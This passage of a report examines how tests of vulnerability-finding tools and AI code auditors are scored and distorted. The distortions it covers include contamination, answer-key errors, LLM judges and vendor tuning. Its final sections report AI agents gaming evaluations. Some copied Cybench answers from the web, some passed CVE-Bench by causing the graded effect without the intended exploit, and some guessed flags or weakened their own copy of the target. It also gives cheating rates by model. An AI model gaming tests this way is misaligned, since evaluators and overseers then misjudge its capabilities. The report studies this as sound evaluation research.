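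The choice of programs has a similar effect in tests of static tools. In SATE 2010, eight of the 24 Wireshark CVEs were buffer errors, but none of the 26 Tomcat CVEs were. The same exercise included Pebble, a blogging program in which security experts had found ten weaknesses by hand. The tools matched seven of them, a far better result than on any of the CVE pairs. But eight of the ten weaknesses were cross-site scripting, the only type of CVE the tools found in Tomcat.

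One popular project can also make up a large share of a collection. In the Java study, 38 of the 165 CVEs came from jackson-databind, a library for converting data, and no tool found any of them. Without this library, the seven tools together would have found 38% of the CVEs instead of 29%. Both figures are valid, so an evaluator should report results by project and by type to show what affects the total.

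Researchers then discard flaws that are hard to use. To get their first 615 tasks, Shi and colleagues started with roughly 2,800 candidates and removed any that had an unclear note on the fix, that they could not rebuild, or that lacked adequate tests. The remaining projects probably have better notes and tests than average. We don't know whether this makes the flaws easier to find.

The record is also incomplete for the programs it covers. After NIST chose its old version of Tomcat, five more CVEs appeared for the same version. A tool that reported one of them in 2010 would have got no credit for it. Past vulnerabilities are therefore best used to test whether a tool finds particular known flaws, because they can't provide a full list of what it should have found.

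### Contamination

Training tools on the test cases was a problem before language models. In SATE 2010, an early machine-learning tool called MARFCAT found almost all the CVEs in the three program pairs, while all the other tools together found four. Its maker had trained it on those test cases, and NIST left it out of the main results.

A tool can also look up the answers during a test. Horusec includes a program that compares a project's libraries with a list of versions known to be vulnerable, and in the Java study this program identified another 49 CVEs. Li and colleagues did not count these as results of static analysis. Checking versions helps a company learn whether its software is safe, but it doesn't show whether a tool can find an unpublished flaw.

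Tests on old CTF challenges have shown that AI code auditors have the same two problems, and the report, patch and discussions of a past vulnerability are usually all public. Several published methods address this, but each has a drawback.

#### Using newer vulnerabilities

Evaluators can compare a model's scores on vulnerabilities that became public before and after its training cutoff. If the model relies on memory, it should do worse on the newer ones.

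| Model and test | Older vulnerabilities | Newer vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *CyberGym* | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1, *CyberGym* | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, *CyberGym* | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, *CyberGym-E2E* | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, *CyberGym-E2E* | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and both groups of researchers conclude that memorisation has little effect on their results. This is plausible for most of the models. But the sets of newer vulnerabilities are always small, and GPT-4.1 succeeded on only eight of 142. Its data are compatible with anything from no effect to a drop of about eight points, which would be most of its score. GPT-5.2-Codex also did much worse on the newer vulnerabilities, so these tests don't rule out a substantial effect for some models.

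This method also stops working as models are updated. The newest vulnerability in *CyberGym* dates from April 2025, and the training data of Opus 4.5 runs to May 2025. The original benchmark therefore has no vulnerabilities newer than that model's training data, and almost certainly none newer than Mythos Preview's, so nobody can use the same comparison to check the 83.1%. Wang and colleagues also argued that the low scores of 2025 were evidence against memorisation, but that argument no longer applies.

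Evaluators can keep adding new vulnerabilities, and Shi and colleagues automated much of the work to make this easier. But people still have to check the tests, and scores on this year's vulnerabilities are hard to compare with scores on last year's. If the new vulnerabilities are harder to find, models will appear to have got worse.

#### Removing the version history

Open-source projects usually come with a record of every change. If an evaluator copies the whole record and then switches the code back to an old version, the agent may still be able to read the later fix in the record. The safest solution is to supply only the old files and block the agent's internet access.

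However, the history is useful in real work, as in Google's scans of Chrome, because old mistakes often suggest where to look for new ones. An agent tested without any history may do worse than it would in practice. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by deleting only the history after the old version. Neither approach removes what the model learned in training, and the code itself may contain a version number that the model recognises.

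Magma instead changes the code around the flaw, by moving old flaws into newer versions of the same programs. A model then can't use the version number to identify the flaw, although it may still remember it. Lipp and colleagues saw no clear difference in how static tools performed on these flaws and on flaws left in their original code, so moving them doesn't seem to have made the test unrealistic. But moving flaws takes work, and somebody has to check that each one still has an effect in the newer code.

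#### Private test sets

An evaluator can also keep the tasks secret. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) is a leaderboard based on 100 private web applications and APIs, which its makers built from their own security research. The agents don't get the source code. As of 25 November 2026, the top model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of the 100.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other 78 tasks are hard or broken. They also have to trust the makers' claim that the tasks have stayed private, and the same site advertises security labs for training AI models. Shi and colleagues instead published their data so that other researchers can repeat their work, but future models may train on it.

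Secrecy is only a partial solution for tests built from past vulnerabilities. An evaluator can hide which CVEs are in the test, but the CVEs themselves are public. Unpublished flaws would be better, but a set of them would not stay private for long, because an evaluator who knows of one in real software should report it to the maintainers, and it will then become public too.

#### Testing for memorisation

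A memorisation probe tests whether a model can give the answer to a task when it has too little information to work it out by reasoning. For example, an evaluator could give a model only the CVE number and ask which function contained the flaw. A correct, specific answer would be strong evidence that the model had seen the report.

The *CyberGym* tasks without descriptions offer a rough check for memorization, because a model that has memorized the intended flaw should be more likely to trigger it instead of another flaw in the program. GPT-4.1 triggered the intended flaw in 3.5% of all these tasks and in five (also 3.5%) of the 142 that were newer than its training data. This suggests that it wasn't recalling the older flaws, though five successes are too few for a firm conclusion.

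Another check is to run the model on the fixed version of a program. If it still reports the old flaw, it may be reproducing the CVE from its training data. It may also have failed to recognize the fix, as most of the static tools in the Java study did for at least some of the CVEs they found, so this check can't separate memorization from poor analysis. On any of these probes, finding no sign of memorization is weaker evidence than finding one. A model that can't recite a report may still look in the right file first because its training data described the flaw.

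## Deciding whether a reported vulnerability counts as found

In a study by Lipp and colleagues, one static analysis tool found either 53% or 20% of the same 192 vulnerabilities, depending on what counted as finding one. An evaluator has to decide how closely a report must match the answer key and how far to trust the key. Both decisions are harder with language models because their long explanations can be partly right.

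### Why answer keys are open to dispute

An answer key usually has one entry for each flaw, giving its type and location, but it isn't always clear what counts as one flaw. One Juliet program requests memory for a record of two numbers, then writes both numbers without checking whether the request succeeded. If the request failed, both writes go to an invalid address, so the key lists two flaws, although one check would fix both.

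Frama-C, the static analysis tool that passed NIST's check on Juliet, reports only the first of the two stores. After that error the program could do anything, so the tool stops its analysis. Whether it has found all of the flaws or half of them depends on whether the second store counts as a separate flaw. NIST excused it from reporting the second store in 114 such cases.

Vulnerability types also overlap. Another Juliet program multiplies two numbers to calculate how much memory it needs. If the result is too large for the computer to represent, the program gets a small number instead, reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The multiplication is an integer overflow, and the write is a buffer overflow. A tool can correctly report either one, but the two reports would have different line numbers and CWE categories.

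In real software, the parts of a flaw can be much further apart, as in the TLS 1.2 flaw in Wireshark. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) cites earlier research in which programmers fixed about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied in a different function from the one where the flaw took effect.

Test programs can also contain flaws that nobody has listed. *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus* (Maroneze, 2019) describes running Frama-C on the programs from DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The tool found several unintended flaws, including a program that released the same memory twice. In a card game called Square Rabbit, the intended flaw is in a counter of split hands, but the function that reads the player's input also reads one byte past the end of its buffer if a line is too long.

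A tool that reports this second mistake is right, but an automated comparison with the key will count the report as a false alarm. In SATE VI, Delaitre and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing only the warnings related to listed bugs. The scoring therefore didn't penalise tools for reporting unlisted flaws, real or not, so the results can't show how many wrong warnings a user would have to read.

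### SATE VI's five ratings

Delaitre and colleagues compared each tool's warnings with the important steps they had recorded for each bug, and gave the tool one of five ratings:

- **Miss:** the tool gave no relevant warning.
- **Hint:** a warning could indirectly lead a reviewer to the bug.
- **Partial:** the tool gave a related warning on one of the important steps.
- **Alternate:** the tool reported the same bug on a different branch of the program.
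- **Match:** the tool reported the full path to the bug.

In the message program with the missing length check, a warning that the copy might write past the 64 bytes would probably count as a partial match. A report that traced the length from the first byte of the message to the copy would count as a match.

Ratings of partial, alternate and match all count as true positives. Any of these ratings on the fixed version of the program counts as a false positive. Misses and hints count as neither.

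The table shows each tool's recall on the 75 bugs in Wireshark, calculated from the ratings under NIST's rule, a looser rule and a stricter one. It leaves out the three tools that found nothing.

| Tool | Hints also count | NIST's rule | Only full matches count |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| D | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| B | 25% | 17% | 3% |
| E | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| H | 17% | 16% | 12% |
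| F | 19% | 16% | 1% |
| G | 12% | 11% | 3% |
| K | 12% | 11% | 7% |

Tools E and F each found 12 bugs under NIST's rule, but Tool E gave the full path for nine of them and Tool F for only one. Tool D would have been the best if hints had counted. A hint may be enough for a programmer who knows the code well, while someone new to it may need the full path. If evaluators publish the ratings as well as the total, readers can choose the rule that suits them.

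These ratings do not help with the four SQLite bugs that ended in the same function, because a warning without the full path could refer to any of them. Crediting a tool with all four rather than none would have raised its recall by 13 percentage points.

Delaitre and colleagues recommend that future tests give each injected bug its own copy of the function. This doesn't work for natural flaws unless the evaluator rewrites the program. For natural flaws, the evaluator can instead ask the tool for the whole path and decide in advance how to treat reports that don't include it.

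### Errors in Juliet's answer key

NIST found errors in Juliet's answer key, which should be nearly perfect because Juliet's makers put the flaws into its programs themselves. NIST found the errors while checking tools whose developers claim they miss no flaws of certain types. If such a tool fails to report a listed flaw, either the tool or the key is wrong, and someone has to check which.

In SATE V, Frama-C's reports exposed three systematic flaws in 416 test cases (Black and Ribeiro, 2016, *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*). SATE VI used a corrected version of the Juliet test suite, but Frama-C, a similar tool called Astrée and a third tool still helped NIST find thousands of errors in the answer key.

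For programs like the one that miscalculates how much memory it needs, the key listed the buffer overflow but not the integer overflow that causes it. NIST added 576 of these missing integer overflows, which make up almost 16% of the 3,666 arithmetic overflows in the corrected key. An evaluator who trusted the old key would have counted up to 576 correct warnings as false alarms.

Other entries were wrong. The key still listed 72 errors that NIST had already removed from the programs, and 26 entries described harmless code. Where a program released the same memory twice, the key gave the line of the first release, which is legitimate, instead of the second.

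The test programs themselves had fewer problems. *Frama-C/Eva in SATE VI with Juliet 1.3* (Maroneze, 2018) describes two faulty patterns. In one, which affected 38 cases, the "good" function checked for an overflow with a function meant for a different size of number, so the check itself could go wrong. Maroneze considers these very few problems for a suite of more than 64,000 cases and a sign of its quality. NIST's thousands of corrections are consistent with this because most were to the key rather than the programs.

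Some decisions about what to include in the key required judgement. If a program writes too much text into a buffer and then prints it, the printing also reads past the end of the buffer. Astrée gave 1,450 warnings about such reads, and NIST agreed that they were valid. But NIST did not add them to the key, because each read was a consequence of a write that the key already listed. A strict comparison with the key would have counted all 1,450 warnings as false alarms.

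### Labels taken from security fixes

Training models to detect vulnerabilities required far more examples than people could label by hand, so many researchers took their labels from past fixes. Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions, labels a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed any of its lines, and labels the other functions in the same file as not vulnerable. This method is quick, but a patch may also tidy up a harmless function, which is then wrongly labeled vulnerable.

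*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) checked such labels by hand and found that 20% to 71% of the "vulnerable" labels in datasets of real code were inaccurate. At those error rates, a perfect tool would have a measured recall of only 29% to 80%.

The true error rates may be higher. Croft and colleagues checked only whether the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, not whether anyone could exploit it. They also could not check the "not vulnerable" labels, because no method can reliably show that code has no flaws.

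Duplicates also made up 17% to 99% of the entries in some of the datasets, so the same function could appear in both the training and test data. When Croft and colleagues removed the duplicates, performance fell by up to 82%.

PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, leaves out fixes that changed several functions, as *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) explains. This should reduce wrong labels, because when a fix changes only one function, that function is more likely to be the flawed one. It also removes many of the flaws that involve more than one function, but not all of them, since a flaw can depend on a function that the patch didn't change. Figures for *ChainVul*, which Sun and colleagues built from a different dataset, suggest that such flaws are common. About 59% of its patches changed code in only one function, but half of those flaws also depended on code in another function.

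#### Can anyone judge a function alone?

Risse and colleagues argue that there is often no right label. One of their examples is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, that divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The program crashes if the number is zero, but nobody can tell from this function alone whether that can happen, because every function that calls it might check first. The missing check in the message program raises the same problem.

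Risse and colleagues examined functions from the most popular datasets and concluded that more than 90% could not be judged without more context. These include many functions labeled "not vulnerable" that would be vulnerable if another part of the program passed them bad data. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed, all from leading conferences and journals between 2020 and 2024, treated detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

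Many of those papers still reported high scores. To find out how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple model using only the number of times each word appeared in a function. It did about as well as the best existing models, so a model can score well on these datasets without analyzing any of the flaws.

#### What later tests changed

Models that can read a whole project avoid much of this problem, and newer tests take this into account. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes a test of 13 language models on 400 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, and concludes that earlier tests underestimated the models by leaving out context. Sun and colleagues also found that when flaws extended beyond the patched code, giving models the rest of the relevant code raised their F1 scores by 7.5 to 13 points.

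However, *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* reports that simply adding the surrounding code does not solve the problem. Sun and colleagues added only the code that mattered for each flaw, which a tool in ordinary use would have to find for itself.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a count of how many possible findings a person has to examine, on average, before confirming one known vulnerability. Its system gives several such findings, with explanations. This count is closer to what a maintainer wants to know, but the evaluator still needs a rule for deciding when a finding describes the known vulnerability and not another one nearby.

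### Matching a report to the cause

The mail program in *ChainVul* shows how much this rule matters. The patched function calls a helper function in another file to get memory for a list. If the requested size is zero, the helper returns a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The patched function then uses the list in two places without checking for a null pointer.

The second flaw in this function is that it uses another pointer, to information about the newsgroup, without checking it. Suppose an AI code auditor reports only this flaw. The table shows how this report and a correct one would be judged under the four kinds of rule that Sun and colleagues found in earlier benchmarks, and under their own root-cause rule.

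| Rule | What the report must get right | Report about the wrong pointer | Correct report that works backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | That there is a vulnerability | Accepted | Accepted |
| Location | The file, function or line | Accepted | Accepted |
| Category | The type of flaw | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reasoning | The same steps as in the key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Root cause | Where the bad value starts, how it spreads and where it does harm | Rejected | Accepted |

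Even checking the exact line may not help, because one line of the function uses both pointers. The reasoning rule, which requires the steps in the key, can reject a correct report. An auditor can start at the helper and follow the null pointer forwards, or start where the program uses the list and work backwards. Both routes lead to the same flaw, but the rule would accept only one of them.

#### How the root-cause rule works

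Each flaw in *ChainVul* has a set of essential lines and a set of conditions. In the mail program, the conditions are that the helper returns a null pointer, the list takes this value, and the program then uses the list. GPT-5.5 acts as the judge and accepts a report only if the report mentions every essential line and agrees with every condition.

This rule can be too strict. The essential lines in the mail program include both places where it uses the list. Taken literally, the rule would reject a report that mentions only one of them, although either is enough to crash the program.

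A language model also wrote the lists and conditions, so Sun and colleagues checked those for 100 flaws by hand. On average, the lists contained 87.8% of the lines that human annotators considered essential. The conditions were correct for 98 of the 100 flaws.

Two other models repeated the work. On the 93 flaws that all three models completed, each pair gave consistent explanations for about 94% to 96%. They agreed much less on the essential lines, with F1 scores of 68% to 74%. The conditions therefore seem a better basis for scoring than the lists of lines.

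#### How often the judge is right

Sun and colleagues tested the rule by having people judge 400 reports written by four models and comparing their verdicts with the automatic ones. The table shows how often the people agreed with this rule, with a rule that accepts every report, and with a rule that rejects every report. Sun and colleagues made the first two comparisons, and the third follows from their figures.

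| Model that wrote the reports | Accept every report | Reject every report | Root-cause rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 44% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 65% | 73% |

Sun and colleagues put the improvement at around 30%. Their figures show that the root-cause rule gains 10 to 38 percentage points, about 25 on average, over accepting every report. That is a very low standard, because most of Qwen's reports were wrong and rejecting them all would have been right 65% of the time. Compared with the better of accepting everything or rejecting everything for each model, the root-cause rule gains 8 to 20 points.

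This test also left out the location and category rules. The mail program shows that they can fail, but we don't know how often.

The judge was wrong about more than a quarter of the reports, but the four models ranked in the same order as when people did the matching. Such a judge can therefore be good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart, though the scores themselves may be several points too high or too low. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the four models, so it judged its own reports.

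*ChainVul* has the same gap as SATE VI, because it ignores reports that do not match the listed flaw. It counts a false positive only when an auditor reports that flaw in the fixed version, so reporting 50 other flaws that do not exist would not lower the auditor's score.

### Inputs, language models and experts as judges

An evaluator can also ask for an input that triggers the flaw, or have experts read the reports. The table compares these methods with using a language model as the judge.

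| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering input | Anyone can run it again | Misses faults with no visible effect, and doesn't show whether an attacker could use the flaw |
| Language model | Can grade large numbers of written reports | Can accept a plausible but wrong explanation or reject a correct one |
| Human expert | Can consider how people use the software | Slow, and experts disagree |

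*CyberGym* relies on a triggering input, which avoids most arguments about lines and categories. But some faults do not cause a crash, even when the grader uses sanitizers.

Maroneze shows how easily this can happen with the mistake in Square Rabbit. The program normally keeps running after it reads past the end of a buffer. The checking tool AddressSanitizer stops it with an error, and Valgrind, another checking tool, gives a warning. But when Maroneze moved the buffer to a different area of memory, neither tool detected the mistake. An auditor could find this flaw and supply a correct input, and an automatic grader would still reject the finding.

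An input may also trigger a bug on one computer but not on another. Delaitre and colleagues had triggering inputs for almost all their Wireshark bugs, but many of these inputs depended on the system. Flaws like the missing permission check in Lunary never cause a crash, so they need a different kind of test.

A language model can judge reports that come without a working input and can compare a report's explanation with the code. But its errors are harder to notice than a failed run, because its verdicts sound confident whether or not they are right. An evaluator who uses one should have people check a random sample of its verdicts, as Sun and colleagues did, and publish how often the people agreed with the model.

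Experts are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but they do not always agree. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had five annotators with experience in software engineering and security decide whether known vulnerabilities in software libraries really affected the projects that used them. Each case took about 30 minutes. All five independently judged the first 15 cases, and their agreement was 0.667 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. After they discussed their differences and agreed on criteria, a second annotator confirmed 88.3% of the labels for the remaining cases without changes.

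### Whether an attacker can use the flaw

A crash proves that a program has a fault, but an attacker may have no way to reach the faulty code. Even if an attacker can reach it, the result may be harmless. Maroneze thinks it unlikely that anyone could exploit the extra byte in Square Rabbit. An evaluator who wants to count vulnerabilities, not just weaknesses, has to consider the program around the fault and how people run it.

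VEX-BENCH tests whether AI agents can tell if a known vulnerability in a library affects a project that uses the library. Scanning tools warn developers about such vulnerabilities, but they mainly compare names and version numbers, so they also warn about projects that never use the vulnerable part of the library. In VEX-BENCH, an agent gets a project's code and the CVE number of a vulnerability in one of its libraries, and can search the web for information about the vulnerability. It has to decide whether the project is affected and, if not, give the reason.

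The benchmark has 75 cases from 35 projects in Python, Java and Go. The project is affected in only 22 cases (29.3%). In another 38, the project can't reach the vulnerable code. The remaining 15 are safe for other reasons, such as the project's settings. The table shows results for the two strongest agents and two common scanners.

| System | Precision | Recall | Correct verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
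| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 87.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| OSV-Scanner | 27.4% | 77.3% | |
| Trivy | 26.0% | 59.1% | |

The scanners were no better at separating real problems from false alarms than a tool that called every case affected, which would have a precision of 29.3%. The agents were much better. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict in 89.3% of cases, regardless of whether its reason was correct. But always answering "not affected" would be right in 70.7% of cases, so precision and recall are more informative than accuracy here.

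GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms than Opus 4.6 but wrongly dismissed more than a quarter of the real problems, while Opus 4.6 dismissed about an eighth. A wrong dismissal can leave an exploitable vulnerability in place, so Opus 4.6 may be the safer choice for developers despite its extra false alarms. However, with only 22 affected cases, the difference in recall is about three cases per run.

The answer key is open to dispute here too. In five cases, GPT-5.5 answered that a project would be affected only with certain settings, while the reason in the key was that the project could not reach the vulnerable code. Shi, Tsien and colleagues reviewed these cases and found both explanations valid in four, because the code was unreachable with the default settings but reachable with others. The benchmark allows only one reason per case, so the agent's answers counted as wrong.

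The experts and agents also saw only the code and settings in each project's files. A company may run the same software with different settings or give more people access to it, which could change the correct verdict. VEX-BENCH covers only known vulnerabilities, for which an agent can look up a public description. Judging a newly reported flaw is probably harder, because the only description comes from the auditor being tested and may be wrong.

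## Keeping vendors and models from gaming the score

Vendors and models can game a score even when the test has a good answer key and a fair matching rule. A vendor can study a public test and adjust its security tool to it. An AI agent can earn points without finding or exploiting the flaw, sometimes by looking up the answer. Either way, the score overstates what the tool or model can do on other software.

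### Top scores on the OWASP Benchmark

Vendors have had plenty of time to study version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark and its public answer key, which date from about 2016.

ShiftLeft, which makes static analysis tools, advertised the highest score of any such tool. It reported finding all 1,415 vulnerabilities and wrongly flagging 290 of the 1,325 safe programs, which gave it a score of 75 under OWASP's rules. The tool scored 100 on the four simplest types of flaw, such as weak encryption and unsafe cookies, and averaged about 60 on the other seven. ShiftLeft's table also lists six unnamed commercial rivals, the best of which scored 33, but those results came from the older version 1.1 of the suite.

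ShiftLeft traced all 290 false alarms to three snippets of code that recur throughout the suite. In one, the program uses the second letter of "ABC" to choose between several branches. The letter is always B, so the other branches never run, but the tool didn't detect this and warned about them. ShiftLeft writes that it could have handled all three snippets and had no false alarms, which would have raised its score from 75 to a perfect 100. It decided that this would be "intellectually dishonest", because handling them took too much computation to include in the real product. A less scrupulous company could have done it anyway, and readers could not have told from the score alone.

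Vicente and Engel (2024), in *Datadog Code Security achieves 100 percent accuracy in OWASP Benchmark*, announced a perfect score. Unlike a static analysis tool, Datadog's product monitors a program while it runs, so it can detect which branch the program takes. Tools of this kind normally have a serious limitation because they can check only the parts of a program that somebody runs. The OWASP Benchmark removes this limitation by supplying a script that triggers every test case. ShiftLeft left its own run-time product out of the test for this reason, so its score of 75 is not comparable to Datadog's 100. Datadog also says its rules for .NET and Node.js programs are equally good, but a suite written in Java can't test that.

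SonarSource, a competitor, decided that it did not want a perfect score. Its *Takeaways from building a SAST product* (2019) describes how the company used the suite to develop a new analysis engine, which eventually found 74% of the injection flaws with a false-positive rate of 30%, for a score of 44. After investigating the false alarms, SonarSource concluded that many of the test cases were unrealistic. It discarded 372 of the 1,572 injection cases and reported a score of 84 on the rest. It also wrote that a score of 100 would be "completely wrong" now that it understood the suite's limits.

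Some of the discarded cases had a flaw in code that can never run. OWASP treats these programs as safe, so a warning about one counts as a false alarm. SonarSource argues that programmers should fix such code anyway, because another part of the program may use it one day. ShiftLeft counted the same kind of case against itself. Both choices are defensible, but because the two companies chose differently, their scores can't be compared.

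The same product can get very different scores even when no cases are discarded. OWASP's official score for a 2016 version of SonarSource's tool was 33. In 2023 a user testing a newer version found that OWASP's scoring script no longer worked properly and would have given the tool at most 3. After repairing the script, the user measured about 46.

### Fraud, tuning and selective reporting

These documents contain examples of tuning and selective reporting, but no evidence of fraud, meaning invented results or tools with the answers built in.

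Tuning means changing a tool so that it does better on a particular test. Some tuning is ordinary improvement. For example, SonarSource learned from its false alarms that its engine had to follow values through arrays and collections, which real programs use constantly. But a rule that handles only the test suite's snippets has little value anywhere else.

The security company Secodis warns that vendors can tune their tools to the OWASP suite because all its test cases are public. Its example is FindSecurityBugs, a free plugin whose score rose from 11.65% to 39.1% between versions 1.4.0 and 1.4.6. Secodis thinks the plugin's makers clearly tuned it to the suite, but real improvement could also explain the rise. The Java study by Li and colleagues is better evidence, because SpotBugs with this plugin did well on the OWASP suite but could rarely tell real vulnerabilities from their fixes.

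Selective reporting means publishing true figures for a flattering choice of cases, versions or rivals. SonarSource's figure of 84 is selective, but the company explained what it had left out and published its own sorted copy of the suite so others could check. ShiftLeft's comparison is also selective, though its table lists the version each tool was tested on. AI companies make similar choices. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its 100% on *Cybench* covered 35 of the 40 challenges.

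A buyer can detect tuning by trying the tool on programs that its makers have never seen. Secodis recommends using older releases of the buyer's own software in which earlier security tests found flaws. A reader needs the full list of cases and the versions of every tool to detect selective reporting. Fraud is hard to rule out unless somebody else runs the tool and is free to publish the result.

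### Licences that forbid publishing results

Many customers aren't allowed to publish test results or comparisons of the static analysis tools they buy. Miller and Heymann quote three commercial licences that forbid it in *The Cybersecurity Threat Lurking in End-User License Agreements*, which they wrote in response to a May 2021 US executive order calling for the use of such tools. They object that users have to trust the makers' own claims about tools that protect important national systems.

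Licence terms that forbid comparative tests began with databases. In 1983 David DeWitt and two colleagues published a comparison of seven database systems, and Oracle's was very slow. DeWitt told eWeek that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of DeWitt's department and said, "You have to fire this guy." The university kept DeWitt, but Oracle changed its licence to forbid such tests, and other companies copied the clause.

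Miller had a similar experience. In 2009 he and a colleague, James Kupsch, published a comparison of two leading static analysis tools, Fortify and Coverity, with a skilled human analyst. The tools found only a small share of the serious vulnerabilities that the analyst found, and they reported thousands of weaknesses that did not matter for security. Years later, lawyers for one of the two companies demanded that the university withdraw the paper. The university refused and won. By 2021 the licences for both tools prohibited publishing work of this kind.

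Vendors still use such terms. Black Duck's 2025 *“AS IS” Temporary Evaluation License Agreement* covers customers who are trying a product before buying it. It treats all results as confidential and forbids customers to disclose "any comparison of the results" with other products to outsiders. Coverity's 2010 licence had an almost identical ban on comparisons. Checkmarx forbids customers to use its service for "competitive benchmarking".

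A vendor can therefore advertise a good score, while a customer who tests a tool and finds a bad one may have to keep it private. As a result, the published scores make the tools look better than they are, and nobody can work out by how much. OWASP published individual scores only for free tools, and Secodis suspects the reasons were legal.

### How NIST and the NSA protected their tests

NIST avoided some of these problems by hiding the tools' names and refusing to rank them. A toolmaker gains little from tuning its tool to a test if it can't advertise the result. Anonymity also made it easier for companies to take part. Checkmarx and Synopsys, which then sold Coverity, entered SATE VI, although Checkmarx's product and Coverity have both come with terms that restrict comparisons. Delaitre and colleagues wanted wide participation because it would produce more results.

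Hiding the tools' names makes the results less useful to buyers, who can read that Tool C found the most existing bugs in Wireshark but can't find out which product Tool C is. The toolmakers also ran their own tools, so the results depend partly on which settings each company chose and whether it reported them honestly.

The NSA ran all nine tools itself, which made it much harder for a vendor to influence the result. It barred the use of its findings in advertising, and the NSA Center for Assured Software's *CAS Static Analysis Tool Study Overview* lists the tools only as "Tool 1", "Tool 2" and so on. But the NSA used default settings, so it may have underrated tools that need adjusting to each project. The study also did not consider price, speed or ease of use.

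#### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies usually test their own models and publish the scores under their own names. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release has to know which model a score belongs to, so the scores can't be anonymous. Testing with default settings, as the NSA did, would also be wrong for a dangerous-capability evaluation, in which testers are supposed to get the best performance they can from the model.

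Independent testing carries over better from static analysis tools to AI models. Government institutes in the US and the UK already do it, and so does METR, a nonprofit research group. But outside testers depend on the companies for access, which can come with conditions. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

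METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would check only for confidential information, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It was free to publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The arrangement is much less restrictive than Black Duck's licence, but both give the company being tested some control over what the public learns.

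AI companies also have mixed incentives. A high score for finding vulnerabilities can attract customers, but on a dangerous-capability evaluation it can delay a release. An outside tester should therefore look for reasons a score might be too low as well as too high.

### Models that score without the intended skill

A model can distort its own score without any help from the company that made it. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, searched the records of its past tests for this in late 2025. It used language models to find suspicious runs, and people then confirmed every successful case that it reported. CAISI sorted the cases into two categories:

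- **Solution contamination** means that an agent gets information during the test that it would not have in the situation the test is meant to represent. It may find a published answer online or a file that the testers left behind by mistake. This can happen even when the model's training data contains nothing about the task.
- **Grader gaming** means that an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

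On *Cybench*, CAISI found four solutions that agents had copied from online answers, three by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's older model o3. It found none by the nine other models. If GPT-5 attempted each of the 40 challenges only once, three copied answers would add 7.5 percentage points to its score. CAISI ran some models more often than others, so the counts don't show which model was most likely to copy. The copying spoiled the measurement, but it didn't break a stated rule because CAISI hadn't told the agents not to look up answers.

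#### CVE-Bench

The clearest examples of grader gaming come from CVE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can exploit a known vulnerability. The agent attacks a server running the vulnerable software and must cause a particular effect, such as creating a certain file or making the server stop responding. The grader checks the server continuously and gives credit as soon as the effect occurs.

The grader checks for the effect, not how the agent caused it. CAISI found several tasks in which agents produced the right effect without using the intended vulnerability. In one, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it took the server offline another way and still passed.

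A CVE-Bench score is supposed to measure the ability to exploit a given vulnerability, and GPT-4o's run provides no evidence of that ability, though an attacker might not care which method worked. *BountyBench* and *CyberGym* reduce this problem by also trying the agent's attack on a patched version of the software.

CAISI examined 15 tasks, and at least five models had passed one or more of them in this way. Several models found the loopholes in some of the tasks. A few faulty tasks can therefore raise many models' scores at once, and comparing those models won't reveal the problem.

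CAISI concludes that successful cheating is fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts are much more common. In one comparison, all 14 models tried to guess a *Cybench* flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but none guessed correctly. Some agents also weakened their own copy of the target's code, which had no effect on the real target.

### Counting attempts

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of AI agents' attempts to cheat on AISI's cybersecurity tests. The agents had to find a flag in a simulated network or program while staying within stated limits. The study counts any action outside those limits as cheating if the agent took it as a shortcut to the goal, whether or not it intended to deceive.

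The table shows the share of each model's 475 runs in which an automatic monitor detected at least one attempt to cheat. The figures are from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

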